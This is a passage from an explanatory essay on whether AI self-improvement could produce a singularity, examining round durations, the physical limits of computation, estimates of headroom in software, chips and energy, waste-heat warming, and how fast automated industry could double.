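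AI systems doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. New copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and records without years of training. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time jump in the number that can usefully work together, but that number would still be limited. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have progressed faster with one Einstein and one Bohr than with a hundred Einsteins. Research could speed up without more copies if developers trained them to think differently from one another, or if each copy became a better researcher.

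Trammell does not claim that this limit will prevent or even delay an intelligence explosion. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than any difficulty in using them, and says hardly anyone has studied how the limit changes. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. Researchers could then see where extra agents start to duplicate each other's work, and how far that point shifts with better coordination tools.

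Trammell's ceiling is finite at any given moment, but it is compatible with a singularity because better technology can keep raising it. A singularity is impossible if there is a minimum generation time, meaning that no round can ever take less than a day, or even a millisecond.

### Can developers shorten the rounds?

Developers can avoid some of the wait for training runs. As Chan and colleagues note, they can keep improving the same model with further training and better tools instead of training each new one from scratch. These rounds can be much shorter than three months. It is unclear how much a developer can gain this way before it needs a new base model, since the gains from fast improvements to an old model could run out in the same way as those from rewriting a scaffold.

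More efficient training would also help, because a model could reach a given level of capability in a shorter run. Suppose the first run takes 90 days and each later run takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Infinitely many runs would take 90/(1 − 0.9) = 900 days. Now suppose no run can take less than a day. The developer still completes its first 43 runs on schedule, by day 890, before reaching the minimum. The singularity disappears, but the generation time has fallen from three months to one day. A developer that used its efficiency gains to train more capable models, instead of finishing sooner, would not shorten its rounds.

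Better extrapolation from small experiments would ease the shortage of computing power and also save time. Researchers could test more ideas between large runs and would need fewer steps that take months.

Chan and colleagues say that there is no direct evidence on how much slow steps would hold back AI research, and that it is unclear how far these workarounds can go. They suggest that governments consider requiring AI companies to report such bottlenecks. Ord suggests reporting generation times themselves, especially for a model's initial training and for the later stage in which it learns from answers that a computer can check. These figures would be more useful for judging the prospect of a singularity than another estimate of the doubling time.

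There is a strong argument that each round of improvement has *some* minimum duration. Every loop that could produce lasting gains includes steps that take time, and a singularity would require all of that time to shrink towards zero. Any particular figure for the minimum is poorly supported. Three months reflects how developers train models today, and a minimum of one hour would also rule out a singularity while allowing nearly nine thousand rounds a year.

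### From human pace to machine pace

If generation times fall and then stop falling, growth should pass through several phases. Ord describes a sequence of four:

1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at their pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls, and the growth rate climbs. Growth is super-exponential.
3. AI does all the research, but rounds can't get any shorter. Growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate.
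4. AI approaches the limit of what is possible, and growth levels off.

A hyperbola might fit the second phase well, at least until the generation time nears its minimum. Someone who extended that curve would predict a singularity on a definite date, but growth would instead become a fast exponential.

The third phase is exponential only if each round improves AI by a fixed proportion, which Ord finds plausible. If each round added a fixed amount instead, growth would become linear. If later rounds brought larger proportional gains, growth would remain super-exponential even with the generation time at its minimum. This happens in Li and colleagues' model when r is above 1, where growth is still double exponential despite a fixed delay.

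In Solomonoff's example, each round doubles computing speed and takes half as long as the one before, so speed becomes infinite after four years. If no round can take less than a month, the first five rounds still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, but every later round takes one month. After four years, speed is then 64 times its starting level and doubling monthly. If physics or engineering stops progress at about a million times the starting speed, which is 20 doublings, computers without the one-month minimum would reach that ceiling about two minutes before the end of the fourth year. With the minimum, they reach it after 61.5 months, a little over a year later.

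## How fast and how efficiently can matter compute?

Computers will still need energy, give off heat, and take time to change state and send signals, however short the rounds of improvement become. Today's chips are probably within a few hundredfold of the best efficiency their transistor technology allows, but many orders of magnitude from the limits set by physics. Signals inside computers already travel at close to the speed of light, so faster processors will spend more time waiting for data from one another.

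### Landauer's limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer must release heat whenever it erases information. The argument takes four steps:

1. Before the erasure, the bit could be 0 or 1. Afterwards it is 0, so two possible states have become one.
2. The laws of physics never merge two different states into one. The difference between them must therefore survive somewhere else, such as in the random motion of nearby molecules.
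3. Physicists measure disorder as entropy, k ln W, where W is the number of possible states and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. The surroundings must gain at least k ln 2 of it.
4. At temperature T, adding that much entropy takes heat of at least kT ln 2.

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, Landauer's limit is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules per bit, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of empty space, the limit is a hundred times lower. Refrigerating a computer on Earth doesn't help, because even a perfect refrigerator would use all the energy saved.

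*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts the efficiency of current AI hardware at about 10^12 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps, such as multiplications) per joule. The two figures differ by a factor of 350 million, but this overstates the gap because each floating-point operation involves many operations on single bits. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls limits on this scale "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware".

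### How much better can transistors get?

A transistor that used only kT ln 2 of energy would be useless, because heat would keep flipping its bit. The chance of a flip is roughly proportional to e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy barrier that holds the bit in place. That factor is one half for a barrier of kT ln 2 and about 4 × 10^−44 for a barrier of 100kT. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) therefore estimates that reliable logic needs at least about 100kT per switch, roughly 140 times Landauer's limit. Neural networks can tolerate some errors, so they could use less energy per switch than this.

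Wires also use energy. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the limit for a whole processor built with CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all of today's chips. Their formula has one term for transistors and one for wires:

energy per operation = QN + CLNV²

Q is the energy lost per switch and N is the number of switches. Each switch also charges a wire of average length L, with capacitance C per metre, to a voltage V. Ho and colleagues assumed that multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes between 30 and 3,000 switches, that the wire per switch could shrink to between 12.5 and 190 nanometres, and that the voltage could fall to between 0.1 and 0.6 volts. In the middle of these ranges, the wires use about as much energy as the transistors.

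Sampling the ranges at random gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule, with a typical error of a factor of five either way. The energy needed for multiplication rises with the square of the number of digits, so the limit for 16-bit numbers is 16 times lower, about 2.9 × 10^14. That is 207 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, a leading chip in 2023. If efficiency kept doubling every 2.7 years, as it had been, chips would reach this limit in about 21 years.

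| What the energy pays for | Joules |
|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at room temperature (Landauer's limit) | 3 × 10^−21 |
| Switching one transistor dependably | 4 × 10^−19 |
| One 4-bit operation at the CMOS limit | 2 × 10^−16 |
| One 16-bit operation at the CMOS limit | 3 × 10^−15 |
| One 16-bit operation on an H100 | 7 × 10^−13 |

Newer work suggests less room for improvement. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives 10^−13 joules per operation as a typical estimate of the CMOS floor, seven times better than the H100, and reports that efficiency gains are already flattening. According to *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Nvidia's Rubin chips don't clearly beat the earlier Blackwell chips on operations per joule, because each chip draws about twice the power. The seven-fold figure is a rule of thumb from earlier literature, while Ho and colleagues built up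 their 207-fold figure from the components of energy use. But reaching their limit would require engineers to optimise transistors, wires and voltage together, so the figure is better read as a ceiling than as a forecast.

The limit also sets a minimum price for computing. Ho and colleagues estimated that five years of electricity for an H100 cost only a tenth as much as buying the chip, but cheaper manufacturing can't reduce the cost of electricity. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar of electricity would pay for at most about 10^22 16-bit operations at their limit.

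All of this applies to one technology. Ho and colleagues left out analogue chips, chips that compute with light, chips that combine memory with logic, and reversible computers, which avoid erasing information.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit is the minimum energy needed to erase information, but a computer can compute without erasing any. An AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. If it outputs 0, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10, so the gate has lost information. A Toffoli gate avoids this loss. It has three inputs and three outputs, and it keeps the first two bits unchanged and flips the third if both of them are 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and running the gate again restores the original bits.

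In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that reversible steps can carry out any computation. The computer can clear intermediate results from its memory by copying its answer and then running the calculation backwards. Frank and Shukla (2021), in *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing*, confirm that conventional machines can't go below Landauer's limit but reversible ones could.

The main drawback of reversible computing is that it is slow. In the usual designs, called adiabatic, a circuit changes state gradually to avoid wasting energy. *Time, Space, and Energy in Reversible Computing* notes that the circuit loses less energy the slower it runs, and loses none only if it runs infinitely slowly. A device that runs twice as fast loses twice as much energy per operation and does twice as many operations per second, so it gives off four times as much heat per second. *On the performance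 and programming of reversible molecular computers* (2021) cites the same square law for a simple quantum system with a fixed error rate.

Large machines feel this most, because heat can leave only through the surface. Sandberg, whose work on very large computers comes up again below, gives the example of a computer that holds 10^12 bits in each cubic centimetre and switches them 10^15 times a second. Even at Landauer's limit it would produce almost three million watts per cubic centimetre and vaporise. Earley (2020), in *Engines of Parsimony*, worked out how much computing a machine with surface area A and volume V can sustain:

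- In a conventional computer, every operation releases at least a fixed amount of heat. The total rate of computing is therefore proportional to A, however many processors are inside.
- In a reversible computer, V measures the number of devices. If each runs at rate f, the heat is proportional to Vf². The surface can remove heat in proportion to A, so f is proportional to √(A/V), and the total rate, Vf, is proportional to √(AV).

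If a spherical reversible computer becomes 100 times wider, its total speed can increase by a factor of 100,000, compared with 10,000 for a conventional one. But each device must run at a tenth of its original speed. Reversible computing therefore suits work that many slow processors can share, and does little for a long chain of steps that each depend on the one before.

Some designs might escape this trade-off. *Gigahertz Sub-Landauer Momentum Computing* (2022) proposes swapping bits billions of times a second, using less energy than Landauer's limit, by relying on the system's momentum instead of moving it gradually. The calculation covers only one simple operation, so it doesn't show that a whole computer could work this way.

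Correcting errors also dissipates energy. It turns several possible wrong states into one right one, which is an erasure, so Landauer's limit applies. In one idealised design, billiard balls compute by colliding on a frictionless table. Bennett calculated that turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would change the gravitational pull on the balls enough to randomise their motion within a few hundred collisions. Protecting bits better makes errors rarer but can't eliminate them.

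### The one-kilogram computer

Quantum mechanics limits how quickly anything can change. A system with average energy E, measured above its lowest possible energy, needs at least

Δt = πħ/2E

to move from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it. This is the Margolus–Levitin bound, and ħ is Planck's reduced constant, 1.05 × 10^−34 joule-seconds. A quantum state changes because its components at different energies drift out of step, and they do so faster when the energies are higher. It follows that a computer can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second. Spreading the energy over more processors makes no difference to the total, because each one then works more slowly.

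In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd applied the bound to a one-kilogram computer that puts all of its mass-energy into computing:

1. The energy is mc² = 1 × (3.00 × 10^8)² ≈ 9.0 × 10^16 joules.
2. The rate is 2E/πħ = 1.8 × 10^17 / (3.3 × 10^−34) ≈ 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second.

The H100 does about 10^15 16-bit operations a second. Even if each of those counts as thousands of elementary logical operations, the gap is more than 30 orders of magnitude.

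Nobody could build anything close to Lloyd's machine. Almost all the energy in an ordinary object is in the mass of its particles, and releasing that energy would turn the computer into a plasma at about 600 million kelvin. Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. The computer would also have to get rid of its errors as heat, and its one-litre volume has so little surface that it would overheat if more than about one operation in 10^10 went wrong. Even at that error rate, it would need 4 × 10^26 watts of power, roughly the output of the Sun, and would use up its own mass-energy in less than a nanosecond.

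Lloyd estimates that ordinary matter can perform about 10^40 operations per second per kilogram, assuming one bit on each of 10^25 atomic nuclei and 10^15 operations per bit per second. The strength of chemical bonds limits the rate per bit. By the Margolus–Levitin bound, switching 10^15 times a second takes at least 1.7 × 10^−19 joules, not far below the 6 × 10^−19 joules needed to break a strong chemical bond. Much faster switching would start to break the material apart.

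Heat makes even 10^40 operations per second very hard to reach. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off 3 × 10^19 watts, more than a hundred times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. To avoid this heat, the computer would have to be almost perfectly reversible while running at the highest speed its atoms could withstand, but reversible circuits normally save energy by running slowly. For any machine likely to exist, energy and cooling will limit speed long before the Margolus–Levitin bound does.

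Switching speed has much less room to improve than total computing power does. In *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, Sandberg estimates that current computers are about five orders of magnitude below the 10^15 switching operations per second that ordinary matter allows.

### How much can a finite machine remember?

Quantum uncertainty blurs the difference between states that are very close together, so a region of finite size and energy has only a finite number of distinguishable states. The Bekenstein bound says how many bits it can hold:

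I ≤ 2πER/(ħc ln 2)

R is the radius of the region, E is the energy inside it (including the energy of its mass), and c is the speed of light. For a kilogram in a sphere of one litre, the bound is about 1.6 × 10^42 bits. Lloyd's more detailed estimate for the same kilogram, converted entirely to radiation, is only 2 × 10^31 bits. One bit per atom would give 10^25 bits, still about a trillion times what a laptop with a terabyte of storage holds. The Bekenstein bound matters here mainly because it means a finite machine can't store an infinite amount of software, however good the software becomes.

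### Size against speed of thought

Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. It takes about 42 milliseconds to cover the Earth's diameter and a little over 8 minutes to reach the Earth from the Sun. Optical fibres already carry signals at about 70 per cent of the speed of light, so better technology can hardly reduce these delays.

Light-speed delays matter even inside a computer. The H100 chip runs at 1.83 billion clock cycles a second, and Ho and colleagues point out that light travels only 16 centimetres in one cycle. A signal crossing a data centre 300 metres wide takes at least a microsecond, or about 1,800 cycles.

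Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, measures the problem with a ratio:

S = length / (signal speed × time for one step)

S is the number of steps a processor could take while waiting for a message from the far side of the machine. The human brain is about 0.1 metres long, its signals travel at around 100 metres a second and its cells take about a millisecond to react, so its S is about 1. If a computer's parts get faster while its size stays the same, S rises.

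A mind that acts as a single whole must therefore be small if it is to think quickly. People's brains coordinate themselves over a few tenths of a second. Using a tenth of a second and signals at the speed of light, Sandberg calculates that a human-like mind running at normal speed could be up to 30,000 kilometres across. The limit shrinks in proportion as the mind speeds up:

| Speed of thought compared with a person's | Greatest width |
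|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 km |
| 1,000 times | 30 km |
| 1 million times | 30 m |
| 1 billion times | 3 cm |

Sandberg also sketches a computer called Zeus, a nearly solid diamond sphere 18,000 kilometres across and 1.8 times as heavy as the Earth. Its processors switch in a picosecond (a thousandth of a nanosecond), and S for the whole machine is about 4 × 10^10. For processors in orbit round the Sun at the Earth's distance, the average delay is 11 minutes and S is nearly 10^15. Adding matter in this way increases total computing but doesn't speed up any single line of thought.

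Sandberg's figure of up to 10^49 operations a second for Zeus looks too high. At 4 kelvin, Zeus could radiate only about 10^10 watts, enough to erase 2.6 × 10^32 bits a second. To reach Sandberg's figure, it would have to perform about 4 × 10^16 operations for every bit it erased. He assumes that reversible operations dissipate no energy apart from these erasures, but losses from fast switching would probably force Zeus to run much more slowly.

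Delays do far less harm when the work splits into independent parts. Adding up a billion numbers takes about a billion steps on one processor. A billion processors can add all the pairs of numbers at the same time, then all the pairs of results, and so on, and finish in only 30 rounds. But calculating the paths of three stars that pull on one another can't be split into stretches of time that run in parallel, because each position depends on the one before. The longest chain of dependent steps sets a minimum time that extra processors can't reduce.

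AI research contains both kinds of work. A planet-wide network could run millions of separate experiments and lose only a fraction of a second collecting the results. A single training run is harder to spread out because of what Trammell calls its serial depth. If a run had a million steps, and each needed a message to the far side of the machine and a reply, signal travel would add about two seconds in total in a data centre 300 metres wide, and almost 24 hours in a machine that spanned the Earth.

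Minds could reduce the problem by working in layers. Sandberg points out that people can react quickly because small parts of the brain handle most perception and movement without waiting for the rest of the brain. A very large mind could do the same, with fast local parts and a slow central layer that intervenes occasionally. But a discovery that needed ideas from every part would still take at least as long as the slowest messages took to arrive.

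### Limits on the level and limits on the pace

Landauer's limit, the CMOS limit, the Margolus–Levitin bound and the Bekenstein bound cap how much computing a given amount of energy and matter can provide. They act like the ceiling K in the S-curve, but they don't determine how quickly technology could approach it. For example, Landauer's limit would be the same whether chips took twenty years or a day to become 200 times more efficient.

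A limit on the level of a resource can also slow growth if improvement uses that resource. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Anbar Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) uses limits on power, memory and bandwidth to cap the speed of improvement in a growth model. For example, suppose a data centre has a fixed power supply and each unit of progress takes at least a fixed amount of computation. Progress can then be at most linear, which rules out a singularity. But the cap rises if better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for each unit.

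Each round of improvement contains at least one step, and a step in ordinary matter takes at least about 10^−15 seconds. By Ord's theorem, this minimum rules out a singularity, but it still allows up to about 10^15 rounds a second.

If every step in a 90-day training run became 100,000 times faster, about as much as Sandberg's comparison allows, the run would take 78 seconds. Shortening it further would require a method with fewer steps. A developer could still complete more than a thousand of these 78-second runs a day, one after another.

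## How far is today's AI from the limits of software, chips and the Sun's energy?

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that effective compute could rise by about 23 orders of magnitude using energy captured on Earth, and by about 32 using the Sun's whole output. Forethought presents the estimate, by Tom Davidson, as a rough research note. It combines three kinds of improvement whose effects multiply, so their orders of magnitude add up.

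| Improvement | Main assumption | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | Training becomes as efficient as human learning, then 10^4 to 10^10 times more efficient | about 12 |
| Better chips | Chips approach Landauer's limit | about 6 |
| More chips, powered on Earth | AI's share of electricity rises 100-fold and solar power raises the energy supply 3,000-fold | about 5 |
| More chips, powered in space | Collectors capture all of the Sun's output | about 9 more |

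*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes intelligence explosions by which of these improvements they need. Software alone could provide about 12 orders of magnitude of improvement, and software plus chip design about 18. Reaching 23 or 32 would also require AI and robots to build enormous numbers of chips and power plants. These figures ignore regulation and diminishing returns, either of which could slow progress long before these limits.

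### Why software has a ceiling

A fixed set of hardware can run only finitely many programs. A memory of N bits has 2^N possible contents, and each holds at most one program with its data. For a laptop with a terabyte of storage, 2^N has about 2.4 trillion digits. If a test gives every program a finite score, at least one program gets the highest score, and no research can produce one that scores higher on that laptop.

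Software efficiency also has a limit. If a training run takes 10^27 operations today, better software can't cut the operations needed for the same result by more than a factor of 10^27, because at least one operation has to remain. But neither argument shows how close the limit is.

Davidson uses human learning as evidence of what is possible:

1. A person's learning takes about 10^24 operations over a lifetime. This is roughly what a brain performing 10^15 operations a second would do in 30 years.
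2. GPT-6 would take about 10^29 operations to train, if the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 were as large as the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4.
3. If each of GPT-6's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, training would have to become 10^5 times more efficient to match a person.
4. Software could do better than the brain. People spend little of their time on focused study, and much of what they learn from is poor material. Evolution also searched blindly, and had to work within the limits of biology. These factors might add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude.
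5. The total is 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

The figure of 10^29 operations for GPT-6 now looks too high for GPT-6 Astra, since it would be about 5,000 times the training compute of GPT-4. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that only about ten models would exceed 10^26 operations by 2026. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum analysis, estimated that even the $140 billion training systems that companies might build in 2028 would allow about 5 × 10^28 operations. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that chip supply could support a training run of 10^29 operations or more by 2030.

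If Astra's training took 10^27 operations, the gap in step 3 would shrink from five orders of magnitude to three, and the total would be 7 to 13. But GPT-6 is only a stand-in for whichever model starts an explosion. A later start with a larger training run would restore some of the room for growth, as would a model that is still less capable than a person.

The figure for the brain is also uncertain. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series on automated economies, uses the same 10^15 operations a second but cites a plausible range spanning four orders of magnitude. If that range is centred on 10^15, a run of 10^27 operations would leave room for software to improve by between 5 and 15 orders of magnitude.

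The step beyond the brain is the weakest. In a comment under *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, the author said the estimates came from interviewing people about possible improvements and asking them to guess the gains. The author called the estimates of the limits "especially speculative" and agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than the paper's simulations allowed.

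There is still good reason to think software can go well beyond human ability. Humans are the first species on Earth able to do science, but that doesn't make them the most intelligent species possible. They also differ widely in ability. These facts make a limit just above human level unlikely, but they don't show whether the limit is five orders of magnitude away or fifteen.

### How much can chips improve?

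Davidson's estimate for chips starts from Landauer's limit, which allows about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule at room temperature. An operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one 8-bit number has to erase 8 bits. Davidson rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Chips in 2025 performed about 10^13 operations per joule, about 6.5 orders of magnitude below that limit.

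Known transistor technology could provide only about two of those orders of magnitude, based on the 200-fold improvement Ho and colleagues calculated. Getting most of the rest would require a different kind of circuit. Reliable transistors need about 140 times Landauer's limit for each switch, and multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes at least 120 switches if the 4-bit minimum of 30 grows with the square of the number of bits, as it usually does. Even if the wires used no energy, this would allow only about 2 × 10^16 operations per joule, or 3.3 orders of magnitude more than in 2025.

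To gain six orders of magnitude, engineers would need circuits that tolerate errors or avoid most erasures. If they learned to build large reversible computers, the gain might be even larger.

### How much power could AI use?

Data centres used 1 to 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity when Davidson made the estimate, and AI accounted for 10 to 20 per cent of that. AI therefore used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of all electricity, and a 100-fold increase would raise its share to between 10 and 30 per cent. Davidson also assumes that solar power on Earth could multiply the energy supply by 3,000. Together these give a factor of 300,000, or about 5.5 orders of magnitude, which Davidson rounds down to 5.

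The 100-fold increase would leave most electricity for other uses. The 3,000-fold increase is harder to accept. World energy use averages about 20 trillion watts, and 3,000 times that is 6 × 10^16 watts, half the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Even perfectly efficient panels would have to cover an area larger than all the land on Earth to collect that much, and real panels waste most of the light.

### Waste heat

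Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. The Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature in kelvin. This is enough to calculate how much the planet would warm if industry released heat equal to 1 per cent of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs:

1. At the original temperature T0, absorbed sunlight equals cT0⁴, where c is a constant that depends on the atmosphere.
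2. With the extra heat, 1.01 × absorbed sunlight = cT⁴.
3. Dividing the second equation by the first gives (T/T0)⁴ = 1.01, so T/T0 = 1.01^(1/4) ≈ 1.0025.
4. The Earth's average temperature is about 288 kelvin (15°C), so it would rise by 0.0025 × 288 ≈ 0.7 degrees.

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put today's waste heat at 0.04 watts per square metre, averaged over the Earth's surface, and the heating effect of the greenhouse gases people have added at 2.7. Waste heat is therefore a negligible cause of global warming now. If energy use grew 60-fold, waste heat would reach 2.4 watts per square metre, about 1 per cent of the 238 or so that the Earth absorbs from the Sun, and would rival the present heating from those gases. Balbi and Lingam expect the simple formula to underestimate the warming, because a hotter planet's atmosphere would also change.

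The physicist Thomas Murphy calculated in *Limits to economic growth* that if energy use kept growing by 2.3 per cent a year, or tenfold each century, the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. By then, waste heat would be about twice the absorbed sunlight. Murphy uses this calculation to show how absurd it is to extrapolate growth for centuries. He thinks energy use is more likely to peak within decades.

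Warming would threaten life long before it boiled the oceans. Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that a rapid rise of about 6 degrees could cause a global collapse of biodiversity, and that a rise of 12 degrees could make large areas uninhabitable for people and most other mammals. At about 42 degrees of warming, the planet could start to lose its water. They find that exponential growth in energy use of about 1 per cent a year makes an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of its start. The table applies their formula to growth from today's level.

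| Warming from waste heat | Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Time at 1 per cent growth | Time at 2 per cent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 degrees | 1% | 410 years | 210 years |
| 6 degrees | 9% | 630 years | 310 years |
| 12 degrees | 18% | 700 years | 350 years |
| 42 degrees | 72% | 840 years | 420 years |

Better efficiency wouldn't delay these dates by much. If every activity released a tenth as much heat, energy use growing by 2 per cent a year would cancel out the saving in 116 years.

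People can't beam waste heat away. In Resilience's *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, a dialogue about Murphy's calculation, an economist asks whether technology could do it. The physicist answers that lasers and radio transmitters emit high-grade energy, whereas waste heat is what remains after machines have used that energy.

Solar power adds much less heat to the Earth than nuclear or fossil fuels, because most of the sunlight it uses would have warmed the Earth anyway. The extra heat comes from light that dark panels absorb and the Earth would otherwise have reflected. The Earth reflects about 30 per cent of sunlight, so in Balbi and Lingam's model an ideal black panel adds 0.3 watts of heat for every watt it collects.

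Even so, generating the 6 × 10^16 watts in Davidson's estimate would warm the Earth by about 10 degrees with ideal solar panels, or about 31 degrees with nuclear power. The solar figure is probably too high, because clouds reflect much of the 30 per cent before it could reach a panel on the ground, but real panels would also need to absorb several times more light for the same power. With a tenth as much power, ideal panels would cause only about one degree of warming, so four orders of magnitude is a safer estimate than five for chips powered on a habitable Earth.

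Waste heat limits computing only by limiting the energy it can use. Murphy notes that electric motors are already 80 to 90 per cent efficient and that LED lights are within a factor of three of their theoretical limit. Chips have far more room to improve, so computing could keep growing on a fixed supply of energy long after most other industries had run out of efficiency gains.

### What changes in space?

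If both the solar collectors and the computers are in space, their heat doesn't have to pass through the Earth's atmosphere. But collecting sunlight in space and beaming the power down to Earth would still warm the planet.

The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, roughly two billion times as much as the Earth intercepts, which is the source of Davidson's nine further orders of magnitude. At Murphy's growth rate of 2.3 per cent a year, energy use would reach the Sun's total output in about 1,300 years.

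Machines in space still have to get rid of heat. If they formed a complete shell around the Sun at the Earth's distance, each square metre would receive 1,360 watts and have to radiate the same amount outwards, which requires a temperature of about 394 kelvin (121°C). Running the machines at room temperature would take about three times the radiating surface.

At 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, the Sun's output would support about 10^46 operations a second. This limit is much firmer than the one for software, because astronomers know the Sun's output accurately. It is far less certain whether anyone could build enough collectors to get near it.

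### Factories that build factories

Raising AI's power supply 300,000-fold would take about 18 doublings, so the speed of construction matters. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar describe how AI could speed up physical production in three stages:

1. AI directs human workers. More productive workers, better-run firms and more people doing manual work might together raise output about tenfold.
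2. Robots replace the human workers. Robots and automated factories then build more robots and factories.
3. Much smaller machines take over, eventually using nanotechnology, because small things are faster to build.

They expect this industrial explosion to start later than an intelligence explosion and to proceed more slowly. Physical work is harder to automate, and a factory takes longer to copy than a program.

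Robots could at first double their number in about a year, by one estimate. One of the methods behind it uses the value that American manufacturing adds each year, which is about half the value of its buildings and equipment. If all of that added value went into new factories, manufacturing capacity would double in two years, and better management by AI might shorten this to one.

Growth would then speed up as manufacturers gained experience. Across the economy, costs halve after production doubles about three times, and Davidson and Hadshar think robots would need between one and five doublings. Once robots cost half as much to make, the same factories can produce them twice as fast.

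This is hyperbolic growth again. If the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, the three after that take three months each, and so on, the number of robots becomes infinite after 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 years. The supply of energy would prevent that. If each robot used 100 watts, like a human body, 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run about 10^14 robots. Growing from 100,000 robots to that number would take 30 doublings, and by then the doubling time would have fallen to about nine hours.

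Waste heat would be a serious problem at that scale. The robots would use 10^16 watts, which would warm the Earth by nearly 6 degrees if it came from nuclear power. With ideal solar panels, the warming would be just under 2 degrees.

Besides extrapolating, Davidson and Hadshar look at how quickly living things multiply. Some bacteria double in hours, but they may be too simple to build anything complicated. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double their population in days, and rats can do it in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore suggest that the fastest possible doubling time for robots is days or weeks.

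One reader objected that evolution had no reason to find the fastest possible doubling time, so well-designed machines might beat it. But a fly is also a poor model of a factory, because it is weak, can't follow instructions and doesn't need to produce steel or computer chips. The comparison shows that nature can copy a machine with a brain in days, but not that an industrial economy could copy itself that fast.

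### Doubling times from industrial data

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, instead used US government input-output tables, which list what each industry buys from every other. Binder combined these with data on how much equipment each industry needs and how fast that equipment wears out. Binder then assumed that robots and computers replaced all workers, and calculated the fastest growth the economy could sustain by reinvesting everything it made.

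Suppose a single industry has machines worth $100 that can produce $60 worth of new machines a year, after subtracting the cost of materials and replacement parts. If all the new machines are used to make more machines, the growth rate is 0.6 per year and the stock doubles in ln 2/0.6 ≈ 1.16 years. Binder did the same calculation for 398 industries at once.

The table shows how *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds the main obstacles one by one, for factories running around the clock with realistic downtime.

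| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Consumption of some of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

The robots make little difference because they would pay for themselves quickly. Binder assumes that a robot costs $30,000 and does work worth $30 an hour around the clock, which covers its price in about six weeks. If robots and computers cost ten times as much, the doubling time would rise from 11 months to 18.

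An economy with today's mix of industries couldn't start at this speed because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder (2026) estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that overall production would take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

Later growth could be faster than in the table. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder assumes factories can change their methods without inventing new technology, and finds doubling times of four to eight months. Automated firms would not need offices, for example, and could choose cheap machines that wear out sooner. They could also return to some older methods. A 1947 steel mill needed more workers than a modern one but less machinery per ton of steel, which would be an advantage if robot labour were cheap.

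Current robot production gives only limited support for such speeds. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with production doubling every six months. But new products often grow quickly from a tiny base. The mature robotic-arm industry made 570,000 arms in 2025, and its production was doubling only every eight years. In the most comparable historical cases, including mobilisation for the Second World War, surges in demand made production grow 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast. Epoch AI assumed that people would still run the factories, so its figures don't show the effect of full automation.

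### Materials and energy

Minerals seem unlikely to stop an industrial explosion early on. Mining is about 1 per cent of American output, so it can become much more expensive without greatly slowing the economy. Binder estimates that, over the first several doublings, worse ores would require two to three times as much equipment to mine copper, nickel, lead and zinc, and about one and a half times as much for iron. This would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 per year.

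Energy is a bigger obstacle. Building enough equipment to quadruple the economy would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* identifies energy production as the tightest bottleneck with current technology.

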